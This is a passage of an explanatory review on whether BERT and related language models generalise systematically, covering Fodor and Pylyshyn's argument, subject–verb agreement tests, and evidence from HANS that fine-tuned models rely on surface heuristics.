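# Systematic generalisation over linguistic cues in BERT and similar language models, and how to test it

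## What BERT computes and what systematic generalisation means

Systematic generalisation is the ability to interpret a word or construction in new sentences the same way as in familiar ones. For example, "John and Mary argued with each other" means that John argued with Mary and Mary argued with John. The phrase "each other" shows that the act is mutual, as it also does after "pushed" or "photographed". A language model that infers a mutual act with "argued" should therefore infer one with the other verbs too. Much of the research on whether models do this uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

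A correct answer about John and Mary does not show that a model used "each other". Arguing usually takes two people, so the model could get that sentence right from the verb alone. The verb "pushed" does not provide this clue. *Inferring symmetry in natural language* (Tanchip, Yu and colleagues, 2020), a study of symmetric verbs, reported that BERT handled "each other" unevenly.

### From word pieces to a sentence vector

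BERT turns a sentence into vectors, which are lists of numbers. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. The smaller has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and about 110 million adjustable parameters. The larger has 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

BERT first cuts the text into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole, while a rarer word such as "flightless" becomes "flight" plus a continuation piece, "less". Each piece has a stored starting vector. BERT adds a vector for the piece's position in the text and another for whether it belongs to the first or second sentence of a pair. Apart from these additions, "argued" still has the same vector in every sentence at this stage.

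The layers then mix in the context through an operation called attention. From each piece's current vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are three further vectors. To update piece *i*, it compares the query of *i* with the key of every piece *j* and converts the similarities into weights that sum to 1. It then takes the weighted average of the values:

new vector for *i* = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ grows with the similarity of query *i* and key *j*.

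Each layer computes several such averages in parallel, and the next layer repeats the operation on the results. Course slides from UMass describe this process as refining each token's vector step by step.

BERT's attention runs in both directions, so "each other" at the end of a sentence can alter the vector for "argued" near its start. In a left-to-right model such as GPT, a word's vector depends only on that word and the words before it. The weight BERT gives "each other" depends on the other vectors in the sentence, so it could be large after one verb and small after another.

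Training sets BERT's parameters in two stages. For the first, pretraining, Devlin and colleagues used 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. The training program picks 15% of the pieces at random, and BERT has to predict the original pieces. If the program picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a blank marker in 80% of cases and with a random word such as "apple" in 10%, and leaves it alone in the other 10%. The program doesn't always use the blank marker because the marker never occurs in later use. Since any word might be the one to predict, BERT also has to keep a context-based vector for every word. In a second pretraining exercise, BERT classifies whether one passage followed another in the source text, which is true for half the pairs. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, still present BERT as the most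 widely used model of this two-way kind.

Neither exercise contains a label for mutual action or any other linguistic property. BERT can learn what "each other" does only so far as that helps with the guessing. If the program blanks out "and" in "John and Mary argued with each other", the phrase "each other" helps BERT guess the missing word because it needs a plural subject. BERT does not obviously need to know that the arguing went both ways to make that guess.

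The second stage, fine-tuning, adapts the model to one task with labelled examples. BERT puts a classification token in front of every input and uses that token's final vector to represent the whole sentence. Devlin and colleagues caution that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning. A small output layer turns the vector into an answer. With three possible labels, this layer adds only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, but fine-tuning adjusts all the model's existing parameters too. If the task requires a score, the output layer can compute a weighted sum of the sentence vector's numbers and add a constant. Tanchip and colleagues did this, but took the sentence vector from the separator token at the end of the input.

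### One vector per word, or one per occurrence

Earlier systems such as word2vec and GloVe produce static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence, so all senses of a word share one vector. Static vectors are perfectly consistent, but a separate step has to combine them, and a simple method loses a lot of information. For example, averaging the word vectors gives "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" the same representation.

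BERT is a contextualised language model, which computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much these vectors differ across sentences that share a word, such as one in which a dog runs along a road and another in which a dog tries to shake some bacon off its back. One measure gives an upper limit on how well a single static vector could replace all of a word's contextual vectors. After correcting for the tendency of all vectors in these models to point in similar directions, a static vector could account for less than 5% of the variance on average, in every layer of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2.

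The words whose vectors varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which hardly have multiple senses. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts drives this variation more than the word's ambiguity does. This matters for "each other", which also has a stable meaning and appears in many different contexts. BERT can still treat an item consistently when its vectors differ, since the output layer may extract the same information from all of them. But BERT has to learn this consistency, whereas a static embedding has it from the start.

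### Cues, features and scores

A linguistic cue is a word or structure in a sentence that affects the right answer, such as "each other" when the question is whether an act was mutual. A linguistic feature is a property of the sentence recorded as a code. For the feature "contains a reciprocal phrase", a researcher or a program records 1 for "They pushed each other" and 0 for "They pushed the car". A simple statistical model can use a row of these codes without receiving the words.

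Many of the tests use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell, 2020) gives the example that "All pigs growl" follows from "All mammals growl". NLI performance is usually measured by accuracy, the share of right answers. The larger BERT model reached 86.7% on a standard NLI test.

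Where people have rated sentences on a scale, researchers use two other measures. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is high when a model's predictions rise and fall with the human ratings. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between prediction and rating, so lower is better, and one miss of two points counts as much as four misses of one point. The two can rank models differently, as in this invented case:

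| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Correlation | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 1 | 2 | 4 | | |
| Model A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Model A's scores have exactly the right order and spacing, but each is one point too high. Model B's scores are closer to the correct values but correlate slightly less well with them.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

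The idea behind systematic generalisation is much older than BERT. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, observed that no native speaker of English knows how to say that John loves the girl without also knowing how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could easily be in that position, because a person can memorise any entry and skip the rest. Real speakers never are. (Vocabulary is different: people do learn "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer".)

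Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by the structure of sentences. "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, "loves" is a transitive verb, and English allows the pattern noun phrase, verb, noun phrase. Anyone who knows these parts and this pattern can form both sentences. Structure alone does not explain why the two are closely related in meaning, so they added a principle of compositionality, under which a word must make "approximately the same semantic contribution" to each expression in which it occurs.

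Fodor and Pylyshyn applied the same reasoning to inference. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from a sentence listing him among two people who went, and from one listing him among four, can also infer it from one listing him among three. In the "each other" case too, the pattern of inference stays the same while the words around it change. They concluded more broadly that thoughts must have parts, as sentences do, and that the neural networks of the 1980s, which they said had no such parts, could not be a theory of the mind.

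Goodwin and colleagues took a working definition suited to language models from this debate. A model generalises systematically when a word, or another unit of language, contributes to meaning consistently from one sentence to the next. An experimenter can test this directly by keeping a cue fixed, changing the words around it, and checking whether the cue still has its effect.

### How much consistency to ask for

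Systematic generalisation should not require complete uniformity, because natural language is not completely uniform. "Kicked" and "bucket" do not have their usual meanings in the idiom "the man kicked the bucket". Even "and" has exceptions. If John and Mary went to the store, then Mary went to the store, but a flag that is red, white and blue is not therefore blue, as Fodor and Pylyshyn noted. "Each other" varies too. When dinner guests follow each other into a room, it does not mean that every guest followed every other guest, so a model that always interpreted "each other" as fully mutual would misinterpret that sentence.

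Goodwin and colleagues describe a scale of how much the meanings of words vary with context. Programming languages and formal logics lie near one end, because their symbols mean almost the same thing wherever they occur. At the other end is an imaginary language in which every word means something unrelated each time it is used, so no learner could generalise at all. English lies in between, and its words differ in how much they vary. Quantifiers such as "all" and "some" vary little, while many nouns and verbs have several senses. The extent of this variation in English is disputed, and Fodor and Pylyshyn suspected that people overestimate it. They argued that "chicken" means different things in "feed the chicken" and "chicken to eat" because the word has two senses, not because context creates new meanings. If context could do that, they argued, "feed the veal" would work as well.

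For neural networks, the greater risk is probably that they vary a cue's effect too much. Goodwin and colleagues point out that a model with enough memory can learn languages far more context-dependent than people can. The useful standard is therefore that a model generalises systematically if it gives a cue the same effect in every new sentence where the cue has that effect in the language. To apply this standard, a tester needs an independent way to determine the right answer, such as human ratings or logic. Without one, the tester can't tell whether a change in the model's output is an error or a correct response to an idiom.

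### Behaving systematically and explaining it

A system can also behave systematically without its design explaining why. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries handles the language perfectly. But deleting one entry would leave the other three working, so the table doesn't explain why every speaker should have all four. A grammar with two names and one relation produces all four together. Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that one can rig a grammar to leave a sentence out, but that takes an extra rule, which would need its own justification.

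According to *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an engineer can build a neural network that represents "Mary loves John" whenever it represents "John loves Mary", but can just as well build one that does not. Some defenders of networks doubt that human thought is as systematic as Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Others, including Paul Smolensky and David Chalmers, argue that a network can encode the parts of a sentence in a pattern spread over many units and compute with those parts, even though they are not literally pieces of the pattern. Whether this explains systematicity or only implements a classical grammar in another medium is still debated.

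A recent exchange shows how easily the two issues are confused. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer, the type of network to which BERT belongs, on small artificial languages that map invented words to rows of coloured discs, and claimed to have met the 1988 challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas object that good behaviour would not be enough to meet it, and that the model's behaviour was not that good. They gave the model 100 new strings from one of its own test grammars and tried each under every pairing of words with colours. The model got 51 strings right under all pairings, 24 under only some, and 25 under none. They did not test people on the new strings, so any comparison with human performance is a guess, but it seems unlikely that many people would get a quarter of the strings wrong under every pairing.

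BERT's design does not guarantee consistency, as the attention formula shows. If BERT treats "each other" the same way across verbs, it learned to do so in training, and only tests can establish that it does. A model that fails these tests is not systematic even in the weaker sense. But because the tests measure only behaviour, passing them may not provide the explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded.

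Researchers hold three main views of what training produces. The first is that predicting words in billions of words of text teaches a model general rules of language, which it can apply to combinations it has never seen. The second is that the good scores come largely from familiar words and surface patterns, such as word overlap between two sentences, so models will make errors when these no longer indicate the right answer. The third is that models like BERT have rich knowledge of context but also need explicit linguistic features to treat a cue such as "each other" consistently.

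## The view that pretraining teaches general rules of language

The argument for this view is that grammar is an efficient way to predict words. The rule that an English verb agrees in number with its subject helps with almost any present-tense sentence, even one combining words that did not appear together in the model's training text, whereas a memorised phrase helps only when it recurs. Ordinary text also shows which verb forms go with which subjects, so BERT has the evidence it needs to learn the rule. If the view is right, pretraining gives BERT categories such as singular and plural, which it can apply to new sentences much as a speaker would.

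Most of the evidence concerns agreement. Grammar determines the correct verb form whatever the sentence is about, so a tester can change the other words freely and still know the answer.

### The masked-verb test

In the sentence "The plate near the glasses [breaks/break]", the verb has to agree with "plate", the main noun of the subject, so "breaks" is correct. "Glasses" is an attractor, a noun between the main noun and the verb that differs from the main noun in number.

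To test BERT, a researcher replaces the verb with the blank marker and compares BERT's scores for "breaks" and "break" in that position. BERT gets the sentence right if "breaks" scores higher. The test needs no fine-tuning because BERT was pretrained to fill in blanks, so whatever it has learned about agreement must come from plain text.

One sentence is not enough, because cruder rules can also produce the right verb:

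| Subject | Correct verb | Match the nearest noun | Always singular |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plate near the glass | breaks | breaks | breaks |
| The plate near the glasses | breaks | break | breaks |
| The plates near the glass | break | breaks | breaks |
| The plates near the glasses | break | break | breaks |

Each crude rule gets two of the four right, and only agreement with the subject gets all four. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of this research, explains why agreement is relevant to hierarchical structure, the nesting of phrases inside other phrases. The verb agrees with the head of the subject phrase, and the nearest noun may belong to a smaller phrase inside it.

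Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, ran the test on both sizes of BERT and expected them to do badly, because BERT's attention gets word order only from the position vectors, whereas older networks called LSTMs read a sentence word by word. BERT did very well. On Wikipedia sentences, the smaller model chose the right verb 97% of the time, whether there was one attractor or four.

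BERT had trained on Wikipedia, so it may have met some of these sentences before. Goldberg therefore added meaningless sentences, on which the smaller model's accuracy was 83%, and sentence pairs that Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, had generated automatically. Marvin and Linzen had already tested an LSTM and people on those pairs. Some of the results, as percentages of correct choices, with the tested verb in bold:

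| Position of the verb | Example | Smaller BERT | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a prepositional phrase | The plate near the glasses **breaks** | 85 | 57 | 85 |
| After an object relative clause | The game that the guard hates **is** bad | 89 | 50 | 85 |
| Inside an object relative clause | The game that the guard **hates** is bad | 95 | 84 | 78 |
| Inside a reported clause | The cook said the plates **break** | 83 | 99 | 93 |

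Goldberg concluded that BERT generalises over syntax. BERT and the LSTM are only loosely comparable, since BERT had more training text and could see the words after the verb. Goldberg also had to drop about 23,000 of the 152,300 pairs, because BERT's vocabulary did not contain forms such as "swims" and "admires" as single pieces. Such verbs tend to be rarer, so leaving them out may have raised BERT's score.

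English verbs have few forms, and Goldberg's test of them covered only number. Bacon and Regier (2019), in *Does BERT agree?*, extended the test to 26 languages and to features such as gender and case. They included determiners ("these keys"), adjectives next to a noun, and adjectives after a verb, as in the French "les clés sont cassées" ("the keys are broken"). They hid the noun, and BERT had to predict one with the right features. Goldberg had compared two forms of one verb, but Bacon and Regier compared an average of 1,468 words per example. BERT passed if it gave the words with the right features a higher average probability than the words with the wrong ones.

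BERT passed 94.3% of nearly a million examples, and over 90% for each type of agreement. Accuracy was lowest for verbs and for adjectives after a verb, which tend to be further from their noun. It fell slightly as the distance grew, and more noticeably when the sentence contained many nouns with conflicting features. BERT exceeded 90% in most languages and did much worse in a handful, but never scored below 60%. Bacon and Regier caution that some languages may have had harder examples.

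The wider comparison was meant to stop familiar word pairings from deciding the result, but it probably only partly succeeds. One very probable word can raise an average over hundreds of words. If BERT fills the gap in "the ___ barks" with "dog" because dogs bark, the singular nouns get the higher average whether or not BERT has a rule. Other words in the sentence can also reveal the number, as the French plural "les" does when "clés" is hidden.

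### Which rule BERT learns from ambiguous examples

High accuracy on agreement does not show whether BERT tends to learn rules about structure when a simpler rule about word order would also work. In *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, Warstadt and Bowman (2020) tested this by fine-tuning the larger BERT on examples that fit both kinds of rule, then giving it sentences for which the two rules give different answers.

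One task was to tell grammatical questions from ungrammatical ones. The statement "The man who is going has seen the cat" becomes "Has the man who is going seen the cat?" A learner could conclude that English moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front (a structural rule) or that it moves the last auxiliary (a linear rule), because "has" is both. Every training example fit both rules. The test sentences came from statements such as "The man has seen the cat who is going", where the main clause's auxiliary is "has" but the last auxiliary is "is". A classifier that learned the structural rule accepts "Has the man seen the cat who is going?", while one that learned the linear rule accepts "Is the man has seen the cat who going?"

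Warstadt and Bowman built three more tasks in the same way and trained 20 classifiers for each, changing only the random starting weights of the output layer. They counted a pair of test sentences as correct only if the classifier labelled both correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Task | What the classifier had to decide | Test pairs correct, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Is the question grammatical? | Above 99% in every run |
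| Tense | Is the verb in the relative clause in the past tense? | Median above 99%; two runs between 75% and 90% |
| Reflexives | Does "himself" or "themselves" match the right noun? | Median above 92%; some runs only about half |
| Negative polarity items | Does a negation properly cover "any"? | Median about 0%; best run 32% |

The tense task is probably the most informative, because pretraining would not have taught BERT to sort sentences by the tense of the verb in a relative clause ("The critic praised a lady who **sang** arias"). Its classifiers still generalised by clause and not by which verb came first. In the question task, BERT could have relied on what it learned in pretraining about which questions sound right, instead of working out a rule from the examples.

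Negative polarity items are words such as "any" that normally need a negation or something similar. "Kids who won't see any cats get the dogs" is fine, but "Kids who won't see the cats get any dogs" is not, because the negation is inside the relative clause and "any" is outside it. All 20 classifiers learned the training examples perfectly but failed on the new ones. Six consistently grouped together the sentences with "any" near the end. In these sentences "any" was also in the main clause, so this mistake could still come from a structural rule, though the wrong one. People also tend to find ungrammatical sentences like the second example acceptable at first, which makes this a less clear test of a human-like preference.

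Success on the other tasks could be a coincidence if some unnoticed surface pattern gave the same answers as the structural rule. Warstadt and Bowman estimated the odds. A classifier can label a pair of sentences in four ways, so they assumed that an arbitrary surface rule has a 1 in 4 chance of matching the structural rule on any one task. The chance of a match on at least three of four tasks is then

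4 × (1/4)³ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁴ ≈ 5%.

This assumes that the tasks are independent and that all four labellings are equally likely, which nobody has established. Warstadt and Bowman also did not compare BERT with a version that had no pretraining (the later MSGS experiments varied the amount of pretraining). They relied on earlier work in which five of six other network designs, without much pretraining, preferred the linear rule on a similar task. BERT's preference probably comes from its pretraining text, but this study alone does not prove it.

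If so, the result matters for an old argument by Noam Chomsky. He held that children must innately prefer structural rules, because what they hear fits linear rules just as well. BERT has no known built-in preference of this kind. But it was trained on far more language than any child hears, so Warstadt and Bowman warn against drawing a strong conclusion about people.

### Subjects and verbs that never occurred together

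A model can get a high average score on a test of subject–verb agreement without having learned a rule for number. Suppose 90% of the subject–verb pairs in the test also occurred in the training text. A model that had memorised those pairs and guessed on the rest would score 90% + 5% = 95% overall, but only 50% on the unseen pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs is therefore much better evidence for a rule than a high overall score.

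Measuring it requires knowing exactly what the model has read. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, trained BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia and counted which subjects and verbs occurred in the same sentence. They tested the model on 23,298 natural sentences and on about 7.5 million meaningless ones, in which only the subject showed which verb form was right. They also calculated how two simple frequency rules would do. The error rates, in per cent:

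| | Natural, seen pair | Natural, unseen pair | Meaningless, seen pair | Meaningless, unseen pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |
| Choose the more frequent pair | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| Choose the more frequent verb form | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

BERT got more than 91% of the unseen natural pairs right, which a table of memorised pairs could not do. In the meaningless sentences, which removed other clues to number, BERT was only two percentage points less accurate on unseen pairs than on seen ones. This is the strongest result for the view, but a learner that followed the rule perfectly would be equally accurate on both.

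BERT's accuracy depended heavily on how often each verb form appeared in the training text. The form "combat", which is also a common noun, occurred 102 times as often as "combats". In meaningless sentences, BERT made errors 2.2% of the time when the correct form was at least 16 times as frequent as the incorrect one. The error rate rose to 62.5%, worse than guessing, when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as frequent.

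These figures alone do not separate two possible causes, since a verb form that is rare overall also tends to be rarer than its competitor. Wei and colleagues separated them by experiment. They removed every sentence with any of 60 chosen verbs from the training text, put a controlled number back, and trained new models:

- To test absolute frequency, they kept the singular and plural forms equally common and varied the number of occurrences from 1 to 10,000. Errors fell steadily as the verbs became more frequent. In a summary of the study, Wei and Garrette (2021), in *Evaluating Syntactic Abilities of Language Models*, put the requirement at about 100 exposures before BERT could use a verb reliably.
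- To test relative frequency, they held one form constant and varied the other, up to a ratio of 100 to 1. BERT made more errors on a form as its competitor became more common, even though the form itself was as frequent as before.

Wei and colleagues then looked for the source of the errors using probes, small classifiers trained to detect a feature in a model's internal vectors. One probe classified whether the sentence needed a singular or plural verb, and another whether a given verb form was singular or plural. For rare verbs, the two probes' combined errors came close to BERT's own error rate. This fits a model that has the right rule but sometimes misclassifies "run" as singular, and so produces "the dog run". A person who had misheard a new word might make the same kind of mistake.

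BERT's errors on verbs with one form much more common than the other do not fit this explanation. The probe could still detect the number of the rarer form, yet BERT preferred the common one. The experiments do not show whether the preference for common words outweighed the rule or BERT had no rule for those verbs. In Wei and Garrette's summary, BERT does not treat agreement as a rule it must follow.

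### New words

Invented words are a harder test than unseen pairs of familiar words, and BERT's results on them are mixed. In *Investigating Novel Verb Learning in BERT*, Thrush and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on sentences with new verbs. English has paired sentence patterns, such as "gave him the book" and "gave the book to him", and a speaker who hears a new verb in one pattern can often use it in the other. BERT made correct inferences of this kind after one or two exposures, far fewer than the 100 or so in Wei's experiments. The numbers aren't directly comparable, though, because fine-tuning concentrates on the new word and the task was different. According to *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models* (2024), Kim and Smolensky also found that BERT could tell from context whether an invented word was a noun, verb, adjective or adverb.

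The evidence is weaker when the rule concerns meaning. A French surgeon and a French carpenter are French in the same way, but a skilled surgeon and a skilled carpenter have different skills. Goodale and Mascarenhas, in *Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings*, found this difference in BERT's vectors. When they changed only the noun, the vector for an adjective like "skilled" changed considerably more than the vector for one like "French".

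The difference in BERT's adjective vectors could still come from memorised combinations, so the researchers invented nouns by generating new word vectors that resembled those of real nouns. The difference persisted. They then trained one probe to predict an adjective's final vector from its starting vector alone, and another to predict it from the adjective and the noun. With real nouns, adding the noun helped the smaller BERT's probe slightly more for adjectives like "skilled" than for ones like "French". With invented nouns, adding the noun made the predictions worse for every type of adjective. Only a related model also trained on pairs of paraphrases kept the expected pattern. BERT therefore responded to the new nouns, but there was no sign in this test that it applied the rule it seemed to use for real ones.

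### Evidence from generative models

Several recent studies use generative models, which predict each word from the words before it. These studies are relevant to whether word prediction can teach general rules, but they don't show that BERT learned any.

If a model has a general notion of agreement, it should use some of the same internal components for "the dogs run", "these dogs" and "the girls hurt themselves". Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for this overlap in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. A unit here is one of the numbers in a layer's output. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they compared each unit's activity on 1,000 grammatical sentences and their ungrammatical counterparts, and selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most.

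Different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of these units on average, but agreement shared only 6% to 8% with other phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found similar overlaps in Russian and Chinese, though not for every kind of agreement. In a comparison of 57 languages, those with more similar syntax shared more of their units for subject–verb agreement.

Switching off the selected 1% of units lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, against 1.7 for a random 1%, though the drop ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another. The overlap is evidence for a shared category, but it is partial. As a control, the researchers replaced nouns or verbs in a way that changed only the meaning. The units that responded to this had a 13% overlap with the agreement units, not far below the lowest overlap between kinds of agreement.

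A rule about structure might carry over to another language. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, trained small GPT-2 models first on English, German, Russian or Japanese, and then on English text without sentences that could show whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. Some models had seen such sentences in the first language and others had not. The difference between the two groups' final English scores measures how much of the rule carried over.

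Little of the structural preference transferred between the two training stages. On the main test, where guessing scores 50%, the helpful sentences raised accuracy by 1.7 points for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. Even from English to English, the gain was only 5.5 points, to 61.5%. When the researchers gave every word a new code in the second stage, forcing the model to relearn the English vocabulary, the English gain shrank to 0.8 points. Keeping 1,000 shared word pieces was enough to restore it. In these models, the structural preference depended heavily on the words used to teach it. The models were small, and each stage used a corpus of only 50 million tokens, which they were trained on eight times. The researchers also froze the layers during the second stage, so larger models under ordinary training may transfer more.

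Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, offer more direct evidence that models do not only track which words occur together. They added vectors for two invented nouns to two models that accept both images and text. One noun appeared with pictures of a single creature and the other with pictures of several, but the captions were otherwise identical and gave no clue to number. After the researchers adjusted only the new vectors, the models chose the right verbs for the new nouns more often than chance, even with three attractors between noun and verb, though less often than for real nouns. Since the new nouns had never occurred with a verb or determiner that revealed their number, the models must have linked them to a category of number that they already had. Both models come from one family, so it is unclear how widely this holds.

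### What the view concedes

Defenders accept that word frequency affects these models. Studdiford and Misra consider these effects inevitable in anything that learns from statistics and note that people show them too. Frequent pairings may even help a model find the rule. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, point out that if "barks" often occurs with "dog", a learner can use the pairing to work out which noun in a longer sentence is the subject. But if "barks" only occurred with "dog", the learner would have no reason to extend the pattern to other nouns, so Hobbs and McCoy looked for an intermediate level of variety.

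This explains how a general rule could develop from particular words, but the errors remain. If a model picks the wrong verb form in most sentences where that form is much more common than the right one, the subject does not have the same effect on its choice in every sentence. The defensible version of the view is that BERT learned a general agreement rule, which strong word preferences can override.

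The view also has to allow for success varying by phenomenon, as the failure with "any" suggests. *The Grammar of Transformers*, a review of 337 papers by Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), found strong results on agreement and weaker ones where grammar and meaning interact. "Each other" involves both grammar and meaning, since it needs a plural subject and makes the act mutual.

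## The view that models rely on familiar words and surface patterns

Fine-tuning adjusts a model only to reduce its errors on the training examples. If a shortcut gets nearly all of those examples right, there is little error left to correct, so the model may never learn the rule behind the right answers. An ordinary test set won't reveal this, because its sentences come from the same source and mostly fit the same shortcut. On this view, many of BERT's high scores come from such shortcuts. BERT's tendency to choose the more common form of a verb, even where it is wrong, would be typical of how the model works and not just interference with a rule it has learned.

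### Three shortcuts in inference

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built an NLI test set, HANS, in which the shortcut and the rule give different answers for half the pairs. They suspected that models use three surface heuristics, all of which go by the words that the two sentences share:

| Heuristic | Treats as following from the first sentence | Pair on which it fails |
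|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" |

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is itself a special case of lexical overlap.

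All three heuristics work well on MNLI, a set of about 393,000 crowdsourced training examples that researchers often use to fine-tune models for NLI. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples that fit the lexical-overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so a model that always used it on such pairs would be right 89% of the time. Even the exceptions are weak evidence against the heuristic, because in 133 of them the first sentence has a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model can handle these by adding a second shortcut about negation.

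HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. For each heuristic, five templates produce pairs on which it gives the right answer and five produce pairs on which it gives the wrong one. The sentences still make sense when their subject and object are swapped, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Otherwise, a model could reject a sentence like "The book read the student" as implausible without comparing it with the first sentence in the pair.

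McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI, where it scored about 84%, and then ran it on HANS. Averaged over the five templates in each group, its accuracy in per cent was:

| Heuristic | MNLI examples for and against | BERT where the heuristic is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 and 261 | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 and 72 | 99 | 4 |
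| Constituent | 1,004 and 58 | 100 | 16 |

A model that was effectively guessing would score about 50%, whereas one that used the heuristics would get exactly the pairs in the last column wrong. The very low scores are therefore much better evidence for the view than scores near 50% would be.

BERT did not always follow the heuristics. On the lexical-overlap pairs it beat the three older networks in the study, none of which got above 6% on any template, so it probably made some use of word order. But it used cues unevenly. In sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", the word "if" leaves both clauses uncertain, so neither follows from the sentence. BERT classified "The doctor resigned" correctly about half the time, but never "The lawyer danced". It also scored 0% when the second sentence swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called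 the judge".

### A hundred runs of the same training

That 0% came from a single fine-tuned model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run began with the same pretrained BERT and used the same examples, differing only in the random starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the examples.

On the ordinary MNLI test the 100 models were nearly interchangeable. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all 100 were wrong on 526. On HANS they were very different, above all where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer (accuracy in per cent):

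| First sentence | Does not imply | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw | The banker called the tourists | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists | The presidents saw the tourists | 12 | 72 | 45 |
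| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Scores on the subject–object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%. With the same code and data, a researcher who ran the experiment once could have reported either a total failure or a score clearly above chance.

This variation between runs is a serious problem for comparisons between models. The standard deviation across runs was 17 percentage points for the swaps. If runs are independent, the difference between two runs of the same design has a standard deviation of 17 × √2 ≈ 24 points, so a 20-point gap between two designs, each run once, would be weak evidence that the designs differ. With ten runs of each design, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to about 8 points.

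Repeated runs also show which failures are stable. No run got more than 4% of the passives right, so that failure probably comes from the training procedure, at least with this pretrained BERT. Success on the swaps depends partly on chance, and even the best runs were not good, given that guessing scores 50%.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of the weights fit MNLI about equally well, and that chance differences in training decide which one a run reaches. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) supports part of this. Along a straight line between the weights of a model that follows the heuristic and those of one that generalises better, the error on MNLI rises in the middle, so the two models seem to lie in separate regions of low error. But curved paths also connect them, and along these the MNLI error stays almost constant while performance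 on HANS gets worse. If so many heuristic-following models fit MNLI equally well, it is a little surprising that training ever finds the ones that generalise better.

All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT, so they may understate the variation. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated the pretraining 25 times, with new starting weights and a new order of the text each time. The original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models on most standard tasks, above all of them on one task and below all of them on another. Small differences in the training set-up may partly explain these two exceptions.

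Sellam and colleagues warn against generalising from one released copy of BERT to the training procedure that produced it. They recommend averaging over copies and estimating the uncertainty by resampling. The researcher draws 25 copies at random, allowing repeats, draws test sentences in the same way, computes the average score, and repeats this many times. The spread of the averages indicates how much the result might vary with other copies and sentences. But each copy took about four and a half days to train on 16 specialised chips, and most published results about BERT rest on a few released copies.

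### Agreement among unfamiliar words

HANS leaves open whether the trouble lies in fine-tuning or goes back to pretraining. The masked-verb test, on which Goldberg found BERT strong, bears only on pretraining. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, took nine sentence templates from the same test material and compared three versions of each:

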